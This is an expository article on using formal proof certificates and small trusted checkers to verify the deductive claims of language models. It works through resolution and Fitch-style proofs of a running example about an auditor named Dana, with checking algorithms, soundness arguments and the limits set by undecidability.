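# Independently checkable proofs for the deductive claims of language models

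## Proof certificates and the programs that check them

A proof certificate is a formal proof that accompanies a claim and that a computer program can check, so the user need not trust whoever supplied it. In the early 1970s, the Automath project in Eindhoven used such a program to check an entire analysis textbook, as its founder, N. G. de Bruijn, recounts in *Checking Mathematics with Computer Assistance*. Engineers later applied the method to hardware and software. It now has another use in checking the output of large language models. A model's answers about contracts, medical guidelines or mathematics often include claims that one statement follows from another, and the prose is equally fluent whether or not it does. A user who doubts such a claim can ask for a certificate and run a checker on it.

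Asking the model whether it is sure adds little assurance. De Bruijn, discussing whether a checking system could confirm its own reliability, compared it to a storyteller who insists that the story is true in the same convincing tone as before. He wrote that we should still have doubts and should look for support from a different person.

### Claims, entailment and derivations

A deductive claim is a claim that a conclusion follows from stated premises. The running example has four premises: every auditor who signed the report is a partner, Dana is an auditor, Dana signed the report, and no partner is on leave. The conclusion is that Dana is not on leave.

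The premises entail the conclusion if the conclusion is true in every situation in which all the premises are true. A "situation" is anything one could consistently describe, not only the actual office. There is no situation in which the four premises are true and Dana is on leave. Dana is an auditor and signed, so by the first premise she is a partner, and if she were on leave, the last premise would be false. Without the premise that Dana is an auditor, the remaining premises could all be true while Dana is on leave. For example, she could be the office manager and have signed as a witness. Logicians call a situation with true premises and a false conclusion a countermodel, and it shows that the entailment fails.

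There are infinitely many possible situations, so nobody can establish an entailment by checking them one at a time. A derivation avoids this problem by using a finite series of steps, each of which must fit a rule from a short fixed list. A typical rule allows B to be inferred from A and "if A then B". De Bruijn remarked that a program cannot verify mathematics by checking the objects themselves, because there are too many, and can only test how each statement relates to earlier ones.

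Rules of this kind apply to the shape of a sentence, and English is too loose for that. The claim therefore needs a formalization, a translation into a formal language. In first-order logic, the standard language for reasoning about individuals and their properties, the example looks like this:

| English | Formal version |
|---|---|
| Every auditor who signed the report is a partner | ∀x((A(x) ∧ S(x)) → P(x)) |
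| Dana is an auditor | A(d) |
| Dana signed the report | S(d) |
| No partner is on leave | ¬∃y(P(y) ∧ L(y)) |
| Therefore Dana is not on leave | ¬L(d) |

The letter d stands for Dana, and A, S, P and L stand for "is an auditor", "signed the report", "is a partner" and "is on leave". The sign ∀x means "for every x", ∃y means "there is a y", ∧ means "and", → means "if … then" and ¬ means "not". The fourth line means that no one is both a partner and on leave.

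A proof system is sound if only true entailments have derivations in it, and complete if every true entailment has one. The usual rules of first-order logic are both. Barendregt and Wiedijk, in *The Challenge of Computer Mathematics*, credit the completeness result to Gödel in 1930 and write that a statement is derivable from some hypotheses exactly when it holds in every structure in which the hypotheses hold. A structure is the logician's exact version of a situation. A short derivation can therefore settle a question about infinitely many structures.

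### Why checking is easier than finding

A checker is a program that reads a formal statement and a certificate and accepts or rejects the certificate as a proof of the statement. It looks up the rule for each step, tests whether the step fits it, and finishes when the certificate ends. A program can always determine whether a given text is a derivation of a given statement, and Barendregt and Wiedijk call this the basis of all systems for computer-checked mathematics. A search for a proof may never end, because no program can decide for every set of premises and every conclusion whether a derivation exists.

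De Bruijn compared the automatic prover to a professor, who does the harder work but can choose the topics, and the checker to a student, who has to digest whatever comes. This division is convenient when the prover is a language model, because the checker's verdict does not depend on whether the model found the proof by guessing, searching, imitating its training data or luck.

A user learns more when a checker accepts a certificate than when it rejects one. A rejected certificate is faulty, but the claim it was meant to support may still be true and have a valid certificate. Showing that the conclusion does not follow usually requires a countermodel.

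### The de Bruijn criterion and the trusted base

A proof checker is a program and can have bugs, so de Bruijn's remedy was to keep it small enough for a person to inspect. Henk Barendregt named this the de Bruijn criterion in 1997. In a passage that pqnelson quotes in *On Kernel Size*, he says that proofs should be public and in a form that a reasonably simple program can verify, and that one should be able to verify that program by hand. The checker has to be short, but the proof may run to several megabytes, as Barendregt and Wiedijk note.

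Checking a proof by program changes how much a doubter has to read. In *How to Believe a Machine-Checked Proof*, Pollack (1997) proposes that the reader study the checker instead of the proof, and so come to believe the proof indirectly. He repeats a remark by J Moore that NQTHM, an early automatic prover, was longer than all the proofs it had checked put together until Shankar used it to prove Gödel's incompleteness theorem. Before then, anyone who wanted to believe all those proofs would have done better to read them than to read the program. Present checkers are often much shorter than that comparison suggests. The checker in Peano Lab, a teaching system for arithmetic, is 234 lines long according to its documentation, *The kernel and the De Bruijn criterion*. A participant in the Zulip Chat Archive (2024) put the corresponding part of Lean, a far larger system, at a couple of thousand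 lines.

The kernel is the small part of a proof system whose correctness alone decides whether accepted proofs are valid. The rest of the system can be large, experimental and even wrong without causing it to accept an invalid proof. Chihani, Miller and Renaud, in *Checking foundational proof certificates for first-order logic*, argue that proving a whole theorem prover correct is difficult and undesirable, since such programs keep changing and contain ideas whose correctness nobody has established. They propose checking each output instead. The argument is stronger for a language model, because nobody has a specification against which to prove it correct.

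The kernel is only part of the trusted base, which is everything that must be right for an accepted certificate to establish its claim. The base also includes the compiler, hardware, axioms and formal statement. Pollack worries relatively little about the compiler and hardware, because a user can compile the same checker with a different compiler, run it on a different machine, and compare the results. He says it would be "incredible" for independent platforms to agree on a wrong answer. But a soundness bug, an error that lets the checker accept a proof of a false statement, is present on every platform that runs the program, which is a reason to write a second checker from scratch. Pollack also notes that the reader sees a line of text, while the checker works on an internal structure that other code built from that text. If the reader misunderstands how the two correspond, the verdict is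 worthless even if the kernel is correct.

### Two ways to build a kernel

Robin Milner's first proof checker, written at Stanford in 1972, ran out of memory because it stored a record of each proof. Paulson (2022) reports in *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture* that the laboratory's machine could address little more than one megabyte and that dozens of researchers shared it. For the checker's successor, Edinburgh LCF, Milner decided to keep the theorems and discard the proofs. In *From LCF to HOL*, Gordon compares this to a lecturer with a small blackboard erasing the earlier parts of a proof to make room for later ones.

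Without a record of the proof, a system needs another way to stop code from passing off unproved statements as theorems. Milner's solution was a special data type for theorems. He and his colleagues designed the programming language ML so that only the kernel can create values of this type, and the kernel provides only axioms and rules of inference. For instance, one kernel function takes the theorem "if A then B" and the theorem A and returns the theorem B. Other code, however long or complex, can obtain a theorem only by calling these functions, so it cannot forge one.

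An LCF system, though, produces no certificate for anyone else to check. Paulson prefers the design but concedes that, because of this, a skeptic must trust the kernel that ran. He therefore treats LCF as an alternative to the de Bruijn criterion rather than a way of meeting it.

The other design keeps the proof. The search part of the system writes out a proof term, a complete record of the derivation as data, and the kernel checks it against the statement. As Peano Lab points out, one can write down the expression for a proof of an implication without proving anything, just as one can write "2 + 2 = 5", so a proof term has no authority until it is checked. But anyone can store the term, send it to a colleague and run a different checker on it. That makes it the natural format for a claim from a language model, since the recipient can choose the program that tests the claim. The drawback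 is that proof terms are large.

Lean is a programming language and proof assistant (a program for writing and checking formal proofs) based on proof terms. Leonardo de Moura began it at Microsoft Research in 2013. Rocq, formerly called Coq, is another proof assistant of this kind, and its logic goes back to the calculus of constructions. *Characteristics of de Bruijn's early proof checker Automath* (Geuvers and Nederpelt, 2022) reports that Automath was an inspiration for that calculus.

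The choice between the designs is not final. Isabelle is a proof assistant with an LCF kernel, but Roßkopf and Nipkow have built a separate program that rechecks its proofs. They guarantee that every theorem whose proof this checker accepts is provable in their definition of Isabelle's underlying logic. So far the checker can handle theories of moderate size.

### Proof-carrying code

Operating systems offer a closer precedent for language models than mathematics does, because the supplier of a program may be hostile, while mathematicians usually check proofs written by people who mean well. Applications sometimes run their own code inside the kernel, the core of the operating system, for speed, but a faulty program there can corrupt anything. In *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, Necula and Lee (1996) had the supplier attach a proof that the code is safe.

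In their scheme, proof-carrying code, the receiver first publishes a safety policy, such as which parts of memory the code may read and which it may change. A mechanical procedure turns the policy and the code into a formula, the safety predicate, whose proof guarantees that the code follows the policy. The supplier proves the formula and sends the proof with the code. The receiver then recomputes the formula from the code it received and checks that the proof establishes that formula.

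The receiver guards against cheating by computing the formula afresh from the code. If someone replaces the code with something dangerous, the formula changes and the old proof no longer fits. If someone alters the proof, it is either invalid or proves the wrong formula. Tampered code passes the check only if it still obeys the policy, so everything the policy protects remains safe.

Necula and Lee tried this on four packet filters, short programs that decide which incoming network packets to pass to an application. Their prover took about 5 to 10 seconds to produce a proof when it needed no human help. The checker, some five pages of C, took between 0.8 and 2.4 milliseconds. Checking was thus a few thousand times faster than proving, though they describe the prover as a toy, and a better one would have narrowed the gap. The proofs were about three times as long as the filters' code.

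The guarantee covers only what the policy specifies. A filter that discarded every packet would have passed, because the policy restricted memory, registers and the direction of jumps but did not require the filter to do its job well. Appel, Michael and colleagues therefore include the safety predicate, along with the logic and the checker, among the things that must be trusted in *A Trustworthy Proof Checker*.

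Lean's developers now recommend a similar procedure. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* distinguishes honest proof attempts from malicious ones and classes unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious. To guard against a seriously malicious proof, it advises the user to write the theorem statement in a trusted file, build the submitted proof in a sandbox, replay it through one or more kernels, and confirm that the theorem proved is the one in the file.

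### Premises, and four questions

Proof-carrying code protects the receiver only if the operating system starts the code under the conditions set by the policy. Every deductive claim is conditional in this way. In the example, the certificate shows that Dana is not on leave if the four premises are true, but it does not show that any of them is true. If she is on leave after all, the certificate is still valid and at least one premise is false. A model can invent a signature that Dana never gave and validly prove a false conclusion from it. The checker cannot verify the premises, so a reader who wants to rely on the conclusion still has to look up all four, which is a more definite task than judging an argument.

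Even if the premises are granted, a checker's acceptance doesn't establish that the formula proved means the same as the English claim. Pollack separates the question "Is it a theorem?", which a machine can answer, from "What theorem is it?", which a machine cannot, because answering it requires comparing a formal statement with an informal one. Necula and Lee could compute their formula from the code, but nobody has a comparably reliable procedure for English. In the example, a reader must decide, for instance, whether L(d) concerns today or the day of the signing.

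People often want a language model's reasons as well as its result. A stated argument is faithful if it reflects how the model reached its answer. A checker's verdict does not depend on how anyone found the proof, which is why the verdict can be trusted but also why acceptance is no evidence of faithfulness. The kernel that Chihani and colleagues describe establishes only that the formula is a theorem, not that the certificate is a proper proof in the format its supplier names.

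The evidence on certificates for language models therefore bears on four separate questions:

1. Is the derivation valid?
2. Does the formal statement say what the model claimed?
3. Is the checker correct?
4. Does the proof show how the model reached its answer?

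## How resolution and Fitch-style proofs are checked

A checker can settle whether a derivation is valid if applying its rules requires no judgment. In *A Machine-Oriented Logic Based on the Resolution Principle* (1965), Robinson required a rule of inference to be sound, meaning that it yields only consequences of its premises, and effective, meaning that an algorithm can decide whether an alleged application of the rule really is one. Logicians had usually also required that a person be able to see each step to be correct in a single act of thought. Robinson dropped this requirement because a computer would carry out the steps.

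Two common certificate formats differ in how many rules they use and how complex each step can be. A resolution refutation negates the conclusion and derives a contradiction using only one rule, but applications of that rule can be too complex to take in at a glance. A Fitch-style proof uses many rules and proceeds in small steps on numbered lines, with temporary assumptions set off in subproofs. Either format can certify a conclusion such as "Dana is not on leave."

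### Turning the claim into clauses

Resolution works on clauses. A clause is a finite set of literals, and each literal is either an atom, which is a simple statement such as P(x), or the negation of an atom. A clause means that, whatever individuals its variables stand for, at least one of its literals is true.

The first premise, ∀x((A(x) ∧ S(x)) → P(x)), means that every auditor who signed the report is a partner. So each person x is not an auditor, did not sign, or is a partner, which gives the clause {¬A(x), ¬S(x), P(x)}. The fourth premise means that no one is both a partner and on leave. So each person y is not a partner or is not on leave, which gives {¬P(y), ¬L(y)}. The other two premises become {A(d)} and {S(d)}. The conclusion is ¬L(d), and its negation gives the clause {L(d)}.

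If these five clauses cannot all be true together, no situation makes the premises true and the conclusion false, and the entailment holds.

Dana's case is easy to convert because no "there is" remains once the negations have moved inward. When one does remain, the converter has to remove it by Skolemization. For example, the premise that every auditor has a supervisor is written ∀x(A(x) → ∃y V(y,x)), where V(y,x) means "y supervises x". Skolemization replaces y with f(x), where f is a new function symbol that picks out a supervisor for each auditor, and the resulting clause is {¬A(x), V(f(x),x)}. This clause is not equivalent to the premise, which contains no f. But whenever the premise is true, f can be defined to pick one supervisor for each auditor, which makes the clause true as well.

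An error at this stage can lead a checker to accept an invalid argument. For example, even if every auditor has a supervisor, it does not follow that someone supervises all the auditors, because two auditors may have no supervisor in common. But suppose that a converter uses a constant c instead of f(x) when it translates the premise. It then produces {¬A(x), V(c,x)}, which means that one person supervises every auditor. The negated conclusion gives the clauses {A(g(z))} and {¬V(z,g(z))}, where g(z) is an auditor whom z does not supervise. When c is substituted for z and g(c) for x, the clauses mean that g(c) is an auditor, that c supervises g(c) if g(c) is an auditor, and that c does not supervise g(c). Two correct resolution steps lead to a contradiction, and a correct checker accepts them. With f(x) in the clause, this contradiction cannot be derived, because z would have to equal f(g(z)),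 and no finite expression can contain itself.

The user must therefore either trust the conversion or check it. Robinson starts from clauses and takes it as well known that a formula can always be converted to them. Chihani, Miller and Renaud, in *Foundational proof certificates in first-order logic*, likewise keep the translation of a theorem outside their kernel and say that its correctness has to be proved. A short program in the trusted base can do the conversion, or the certificate can record it step by step. Most steps only rearrange a formula into an equivalent one. Once the negations have been moved inward, the checker tests at each Skolem step that the function symbol is new and that its arguments include the variable of every "for every" whose scope contains the "there is". The mistaken constant c fails the second test.

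### The refutation

The resolution rule takes two clauses, one containing an atom and the other containing its negation. It removes that pair and collects all the remaining literals in a new clause, the resolvent. One may first substitute terms for variables in either clause, as long as every occurrence of a variable gets the same term. In the table, the first line cited contains the unnegated atom.

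| Line | Clause | Source | Substitution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | {¬A(x), ¬S(x), P(x)} | first premise | |
| 2 | {A(d)} | second premise | |
| 3 | {S(d)} | third premise | |
| 4 | {¬P(y), ¬L(y)} | fourth premise | |
| 5 | {L(d)} | negated conclusion | |
| 6 | {¬S(d), P(d)} | 2 and 1, removing A(d) | d for x in line 1 |
| 7 | {P(d)} | 3 and 6, removing S(d) | none |
| 8 | {¬L(d)} | 7 and 4, removing P(d) | d for y in line 4 |
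| 9 | { } | 5 and 8, removing L(d) | none |

Line 9 is the empty clause. A clause is true only if at least one of its literals is true, so a clause without literals is false in every situation. In this refutation, line 8 is already the conclusion, and the last step resolves it with its negation. Other refutations use the negated conclusion much earlier.

To check such a certificate, a program needs to do little more than apply substitutions and compare sets:

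```
check_refutation(given_clauses, certificate):
    for k = 1 to length(certificate):
        C = clause on line k
        if line k is a given clause:
            reject unless C is in given_clauses
        else:
            read i, j, atom a, substitutions s and t from line k
            reject unless i < k and j < k
            D = apply s to every literal of line i
            E = apply t to every literal of line j
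            reject unless a is in D and ¬a is in E
            reject unless C = (D without a) ∪ (E without ¬a)
    accept if the last clause is empty; otherwise reject
```

At line 8, for example, D is {P(d)} and E is {¬P(d), ¬L(d)}. Removing P(d) and ¬P(d) leaves {¬L(d)}, which matches the clause in the certificate. Each clause has its own substitution because variables in different clauses are independent, even if both clauses use the letter x.

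Chihani and colleagues describe a sparser format. Their certificate lists the clauses, gives the number that come from the original problem, and adds triples (i, j, k), each standing for the claim that clauses i and j resolve to clause k. It omits the substitutions, so the checker has to find them. Robinson's paper gives a method for this, called unification. It finds the first place where two expressions differ, replaces a variable there with the expression opposite it, and repeats this until the two are identical. It fails if there is no variable to replace, or if the variable occurs inside the opposite expression, as in the supervisor example. A checker that omitted that last test could accept the fallacy even after a correct conversion. A program that reads its substitutions from the certificate needs no unification code.

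### Why an accepted refutation is right

To prove soundness, we show that any structure that makes all the given clauses true also makes every line of an accepted certificate true. We use induction on the line number, showing that each line is true in that structure if all the earlier ones are.

A given clause is true by assumption, since the checker has confirmed that it is in the list. If line k is derived from lines i and j, the checker has confirmed that i and j are both smaller than k, so the induction can treat those lines as already true. Without that test, two unsupported lines could cite each other. Lines i and j are true whatever individuals their variables stand for, so the clauses D and E, which come from substituting terms for those variables, are true as well. This inference is valid only if the program replaces every occurrence of a variable with the same term. For example,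 "x is not an auditor or x is a partner" implies "Dana is not an auditor or Dana is a partner", but not "Dana is not an auditor or Rosa is a partner".

For any values of the remaining variables, the atom a is either true or false. If it is true, ¬a is false, so some other literal of E must be true, and the comparison in the last test guarantees that C contains it. If a is false, some other literal of D is true, and C contains that one. Either way, C is true. This argument doesn't use the test that a is in D and ¬a is in E, which only ensures that the step is a genuine resolution. If a were missing from D, for example, C would contain all of D and would still be true.

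The last line is the empty clause, which no structure makes true, so no structure makes all the given clauses true. To conclude that the premises entail the conclusion, we also need the conversion to preserve satisfiability, meaning that if some structure makes the premises true and the conclusion false, then some structure makes all the clauses true. Correct Skolemization has this property, but the version with the constant c does not. Soundness doesn't require the converse, that satisfiable clauses come only from satisfiable formulas, but without it a true entailment might have no refutation.

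The checker's last test rejects a certificate that takes {p, q} and {¬p, ¬q} to the empty clause in one step, even though each literal in the first clause has its opposite in the second. If the certificate names p as the atom, the step leaves {q, ¬q}, which is not the empty clause. Naming q instead leaves {p, ¬p}. The two original clauses are compatible. Let p be "Dana signed on Monday" and q be "Dana signed on Tuesday". Together, the clauses mean that she signed on at least one of the two days but not both, which holds if p is true and q is false. The induction would fail at the same point, because when p is true, the literal that keeps the second clause true is ¬q, which the faulty step drops.

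A valid resolution step can remove more than two literals, because a substitution can make literals in the same clause identical. Robinson proves that an associative system in which the equations x·a = b and a·y = b always have solutions has a right identity element. His refutation takes three steps from four clauses. In the first step, a substitution makes two literals of one clause identical, and since a clause is a set, they count as one. The resolution rule then removes this literal from its clause and its opposite from the other clause. Robinson says the steps are too complex for a person to grasp in a single act. The checker needs no extra rule for them, because it applies the substitution before it removes anything.

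Some tests could also be looser without letting in an invalid proof. Adding a literal to a true clause leaves it true, so a checker might accept a C that contains more than the resolvent. Chihani and colleagues point out that their kernel does this. From p(x) ∨ r(f(x)) and ¬p(f(x)) ∨ q(x), the resolvent is r(f(f(x))) ∨ q(x), but their check also accepts a clause with an unnecessarily specific substitution and an extra literal, which makes no difference to a user who only wants to know about Dana.

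### The Fitch-style proof

In 1934 the logician Stanisław Jaśkowski drew boxes around the parts of a proof that depended on a temporary assumption. Frederic Fitch's 1952 version kept only the left side of each box, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Deduction Systems in Logic* (2021), and most modern elementary textbooks use some variant of it. In the proof below, vertical bars mark the subproof.

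```
 1    ∀x((A(x) ∧ S(x)) → P(x))     premise
 2    A(d)                         premise
 3    S(d)                         premise
 4    ¬∃y(P(y) ∧ L(y))             premise
 5    (A(d) ∧ S(d)) → P(d)         ∀E 1
 6    A(d) ∧ S(d)                  ∧I 2, 3
 7    P(d)                         →E 5, 6
 8    | L(d)                       assumption
 9    | P(d) ∧ L(d)                ∧I 7, 8
10    | ∃y(P(y) ∧ L(y))            ∃I 9
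11    | ⊥                          ¬E 4, 10
12    ¬L(d)                        ¬I 8–11
```

The sign ⊥ stands for a contradiction. Each rule either introduces a logical sign (I) or eliminates one (E). The Dana proof uses six of them, with X and Y for any formulas, F(x) for any formula about x, and t for any name or other term:

| Rule | What it cites | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| ∧I | X, and Y | X ∧ Y |
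| →E | X → Y, and X | Y |
| ∀E | ∀x F(x) | F(t) |
| ∃I | F(t) | ∃x F(x) |
| ¬E | ¬X, and X | ⊥ |
| ¬I | a subproof from X to ⊥ | ¬X |

A full system has more rules, such as →I, which lets one conclude X → Y by citing a subproof from X to Y. Another rule permits indirect proof, in which one assumes ¬X, reaches a contradiction and concludes X.

Unlike the six rules, two quantifier rules have conditions on names. The rule ∀I goes from F(c) to ∀x F(x), provided that c stands for an arbitrary individual. For example, one could replace Dana with such a c, assume A(c) ∧ S(c), derive ¬L(c) as before, close the subproof, and conclude that no auditor who signed the report is on leave. One cannot go from line 7, P(d), to the conclusion that everyone is a partner, because lines 2 and 3 contain assumptions about Dana. The rule ∃E starts from ∃x F(x) and opens a subproof that assumes F(c), where c is a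 temporary name for the unknown individual. Any conclusion the subproof reaches that does not mention c then holds outside it.

### Checking a Fitch-style proof

Most of the difficulty in a Fitch checker lies in keeping track of which assumptions are in force. The Open Logic Project's *Basic rules for TFL*, a textbook chapter on the propositional part of such a system, gives exact conditions for this. A rule may cite an individual line only if the line comes earlier and does not lie in a subproof that has already closed. If a rule cites a whole subproof, that subproof must end before the rule applies, it must not lie inside another closed subproof, and its last line must not belong to a subproof nested within it. The algorithm below includes these conditions and the conditions on names:

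```
check_fitch(premises, conclusion, proof):
    for n = 1 to length(proof):
        new = formula on line n
        close every subproof that ends at line n − 1
        if the rule is "premise":
            reject unless new is in premises and no subproof is open
        else if the rule is "assumption":
            open a subproof that starts at line n
        else:
            for each cited line i:
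                reject unless i < n
                reject if i lies in a closed subproof
            for each cited subproof i–j:
                reject unless j < n and the subproof is closed
                reject if it lies inside another closed subproof
                reject if line j lies in a subproof nested within it
            reject unless new and the cited formulas fit the rule
            if the rule is ∀I or ∃E, with temporary name c:
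                reject if c occurs in a premise or an open assumption
                reject if c occurs in new
                for ∃E, reject if c occurs in the cited ∃ formula
    accept if new is the conclusion and no subproof is open
```

The program uses pattern matching to check that a line fits its rule. For line 7, it checks that line 5 has the form X → Y, line 6 is X, and line 7 is Y. For line 12, it checks that the subproof starts with some formula X and ends with ⊥, and that line 12 is ¬X.

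Existing checkers work in much the same way. *Source code for unicode_fol_kit.atp.fitch* describes a Python module that looks up each line's rule in a table and handles nested subproofs and the discharge of assumptions. The Open Logic Project's public *Natural deduction proof editor and checker* lets users enter and check Fitch-style proofs.

A proof that violates the scope conditions can be hard to spot by eye. Suppose that the only premise is that if Dana is on leave, Rosa signed the report:

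```
1    L(d) → S(r)      premise
2    | L(d)           assumption
3    | S(r)           →E 1, 2
4    L(d) → S(r)      →I 2–3
5    S(r)             →E 4, 2
```

Each line fits the pattern of its rule. Line 4 is correct, and lines 4 and 2 have the right form for deriving line 5 by →E. But line 2 is in the subproof that closed after line 3, so the checker rejects line 5 at the scope test. The conclusion does not follow, since Dana may be at work and Rosa may not have signed anything. The Open Logic Project deliberately makes the same error to get from the premise that Anne is fast to the conclusion that Queen Boudica stood twenty feet tall.

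### Why an accepted Fitch-style proof is right

A line in a Fitch-style proof need not follow from the premises alone. Line 9 of the Dana proof, for example, says that she is a partner on leave, which the premises rule out. The soundness proof therefore shows that each line is entailed by the premises together with the assumptions of all subproofs open at that line. The Open Logic Project's chapter *Soundness* calls such a line "shiny" and proves by induction that every line is shiny. LibreTexts' *Soundness for Derivations Formal Details* says that running an induction on the lines inside another on the complexity of the derivation also works but is "a mess".

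Each premise or assumption is shiny because it depends on itself. For any other line n, suppose that all earlier lines are shiny, and take a structure in which everything line n depends on is true.

If the rule cites individual lines, the scope test ensures that every subproof around a cited line is still open at line n. Line n therefore depends on everything that the cited line depends on, so the structure makes the cited formula true. The pattern test then ensures that the formula on line n follows from the cited formulas. With →E, for example, X → Y and X are both true in the structure, so Y is too. In the faulty proof about Rosa, this argument fails because line 2 depends on L(d) and line 5 doesn't.

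When line n uses ¬I, it cites a subproof from X to ⊥. The three conditions on citing subproofs ensure that the subproof's last line depends only on X and what line n depends on. Without them, it could also depend on the assumption of a containing subproof that had already closed, or of a nested subproof that was still open at the last line. The last line is shiny and no structure makes ⊥ true, so no structure makes X true along with everything line n depends on. X is therefore false in the chosen structure, and ¬X is true.

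The soundness of the quantifier rules depends on the tests on names. Suppose that line n comes from F(c) by ∀I, and take a structure in which the premises and open assumptions are true. Choose any individual in the structure and let c refer to it, changing nothing else. The premises and open assumptions are still true, since c occurs in none of them. The earlier line is shiny (its premises and open assumptions entail it), so F(c) is true under the new reference, and F is true of the chosen individual. Since we could have chosen any individual, F is true of everyone. The new formula must not contain c, because changing what c refers to could then change what the formula says. For example, if everyone trusts herself, then c trusts c, but it does not follow that everyone trusts c.

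For ∃E, some individual satisfies F because ∃x F(x) is true. Let c refer to that individual. The open assumptions don't mention c, so they remain true, and F(c) is now true too. The last formula of the subproof must therefore be true. That formula doesn't contain c either, so it was also true before we changed what c refers to.

The conclusion of an accepted proof is its last line, which lies outside all subproofs. It therefore depends only on the premises, so the premises entail it. The University of Waterloo's *Soundness Theorem* proves this for first-order logic by induction on the line number.

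Logicians have published faulty conditions on names. Some textbooks replace the rules that use subproofs with two shorter ones, from ∃x F(x) to F(c) and from F(c) to ∀x F(x). Without restrictions, one can derive "everyone is on leave" from "someone is on leave" in two steps. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that several editions of Irving Copi's 1954 textbook had different incorrect sets of restrictions. A checker that implemented one of those sets without any programming error would still accept invalid proofs. Carnap, a program for teaching logic, supports a version of the first rule in which the new variable must not occur on any earlier line.

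The developers of the teaching tool NaDeA responded to this sort of risk by defining their rules, including the side conditions and the substitution procedure, in the proof assistant Isabelle and proving them sound there. *NaDeA* (2015) describes the tool, which runs in a browser and can display proofs in a style close to Fitch's. The web program is unverified. According to *Isabelle/HOL as a Meta-Language for Teaching Logic* (2020), a user who doubts its result can export the proof to Isabelle, which rechecks each rule application.

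### What checking costs

If formulas stay below a fixed length, both algorithms do a bounded amount of work per line, so checking time grows in proportion to the number of lines. To test scope, the program only needs to record whether the innermost subproof around each line is open, because any subproof containing an open one must also be open.

Formulas may also grow with the proof. The program has to process a long line again each time another line uses it as a source. A substitution can insert a long term in many places, and a test on names may have to search all the open assumptions. If a certificate contains N symbols in total, including its substitutions, checking it in either format takes at most about N² steps with sensible data structures, apart from small lookup factors. Doubling the certificate's length can therefore roughly quadruple the checking time in the worst case, which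 is still mild growth compared with that of a search for a proof.

These figures assume a certificate that spells out every step. In *Foundational Proof Certificates*, Miller discusses formats that leave part of the reconstruction to the checker. At one extreme, a certificate for a propositional formula can be a constant-size instruction to construct the whole proof by a standard procedure, which may take exponential time. A recipient who wants predictable checking times should require all substitutions and citations in full. Even short claims may need enormous proofs when every step is written out.

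### Choosing between the formats

Resolution needs a smaller kernel than a Fitch system if only the checking algorithm is counted. It has one rule and no subproofs, and its only side condition is that substitution be uniform. A full Fitch system has well over a dozen rules, with scope conditions throughout and conditions on names in two of them. But a user of resolution must also either trust the clause converter or check its output, and the supervisor example shows that the converter deserves as much suspicion as the kernel. A Fitch checker needs no converter because it works directly on the original formulas.

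The same kernel can also check different proof formats. Chihani and colleagues express the rules of a single proof system for classical logic as fourteen short program clauses. Separate definitions outside the kernel specify how it reads each certificate format. With a more general version of the kernel, they check both resolution refutations and natural-deduction proofs in intuitionistic logic, a weaker logic without the general principle that every statement is either true or false. The Dana proof uses only rules that intuitionistic logic allows.

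Fitch-style proofs are closer to ordinary argument than resolution proofs are. Harvey Mudd College's *Natural Deduction in Predicate Logic* uses natural deduction because it is closely connected to traditional proofs in mathematics and computer science. In the Dana proof, lines 5 to 7 derive that she is a partner from the fact that she is an auditor who signed, and the subproof begins by supposing that she is on leave. An informal explanation would follow the same steps. The resolution clause {¬A(x), ¬S(x), P(x)}, by contrast, doesn't distinguish the conditions, being an auditor and having signed, from the consequence, being a partner.

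This advantage shrinks as proofs grow. *Constructive Analysis in the Agda Proof Assistant* (2022) observes that a fully formal proof of even a simple logical law has so much detail that the reader loses the intuition behind it, although errors become easy to identify. A reader can still ask why a particular line holds. Miller's project does not assume that people can read the proofs it checks.

A proof format for language models should also be easy to explain. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026) uses a simplified natural-deduction language whose description fits in a short prompt. Its checker tolerates small deviations in notation and reports the first substantive error. This helps diagnose a model's mistakes, but a certificate needs a strict verdict, so a user who allows notation to be repaired should run the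 ordinary checker on the repaired proof.

The Fitch format usually makes it easier for a person to compare the formal statement with the English claim. A Fitch proof opens with the premises and ends with the conclusion, all as they were formalized. A resolution certificate starts with clauses and ends with the empty clause, so the reader has to work back through the conversion to clauses to find out what it proved.

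## Which claims have certificates, and how large these are

By Gödel's completeness theorem, every true first-order entailment has a Fitch-style proof. Robinson proved the corresponding result for resolution, so the choice of format does not restrict which claims a user can certify. Completeness guarantees that a certificate exists but does not limit its length.

### What a failed search shows

Church and Turing independently proved in 1936 that no program can decide every first-order claim, so no computable function of a claim's length gives an upper limit on the length of its shortest proof. If there were such a function, a program could compute its value b for a given claim, list every text of up to b symbols and run the checker on each. The conclusion would follow if the checker accepted one of these texts. Otherwise the claim would have no proof, and by completeness the conclusion would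 not follow. The program would thus decide every claim, which is impossible.

Limiting proofs to 2ⁿ symbols for a claim of n symbols excludes some true claims, and so does any larger limit calculated from n. If a model returns no certificate, or a prover searches for a month without finding one, the claim may still be true.

Some simple claims are exempt, such as the one about Dana, in which every predicate applies to one individual at a time. Its four predicates distinguish at most 2⁴ = 16 kinds of individual, and keeping one individual of each kind does not change which of the formulas are true. So if the claim had a countermodel, it would have one with at most 16 individuals, and a program could check every model up to that size. Once claims may contain a two-place relation such as "supervises", no method can decide all of them.

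### Certificates that a conclusion does not follow

A finite countermodel certifies that an entailment fails. The earlier countermodel, in which Dana is on leave and signed the report as office manager rather than as an auditor, needs only one individual. The checker evaluates each formula in the countermodel and accepts if the premises are true and the conclusion is false. For a countermodel with m individuals and a formula with k nested quantifiers, it checks at most about mᵏ cases.

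Some false entailments have only infinite countermodels. Let R(x,y) mean "x outranks y", and consider this argument:

| English | Formal version |
|---|---|
| No one outranks herself | ∀x ¬R(x,x) |
| If x outranks y and y outranks z, then x outranks z | ∀x∀y∀z((R(x,y) ∧ R(y,z)) → R(x,z)) |
| Therefore there is someone whom no one outranks | ∃x∀y ¬R(y,x) |

In a countermodel, every person has someone who outranks them, so a chain that starts with anyone and moves each time to someone who outranks the last person never ends. By the second premise, each new person outranks everyone earlier in the chain. By the first premise, no one can appear twice, so the countermodel is infinite. The positive integers are one such countermodel if "outranks" means "is greater than", because this is a strict order with no greatest element.

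A program cannot test every integer, so a certificate of this kind has to describe the structure and prove that it satisfies the premises but not the conclusion. That is easy for the integers, but no format can cover all false entailments. If one did, a program could search for a proof and a certificate of failure at the same time. One of the searches would always succeed, so first-order logic would be decidable, which it is not.

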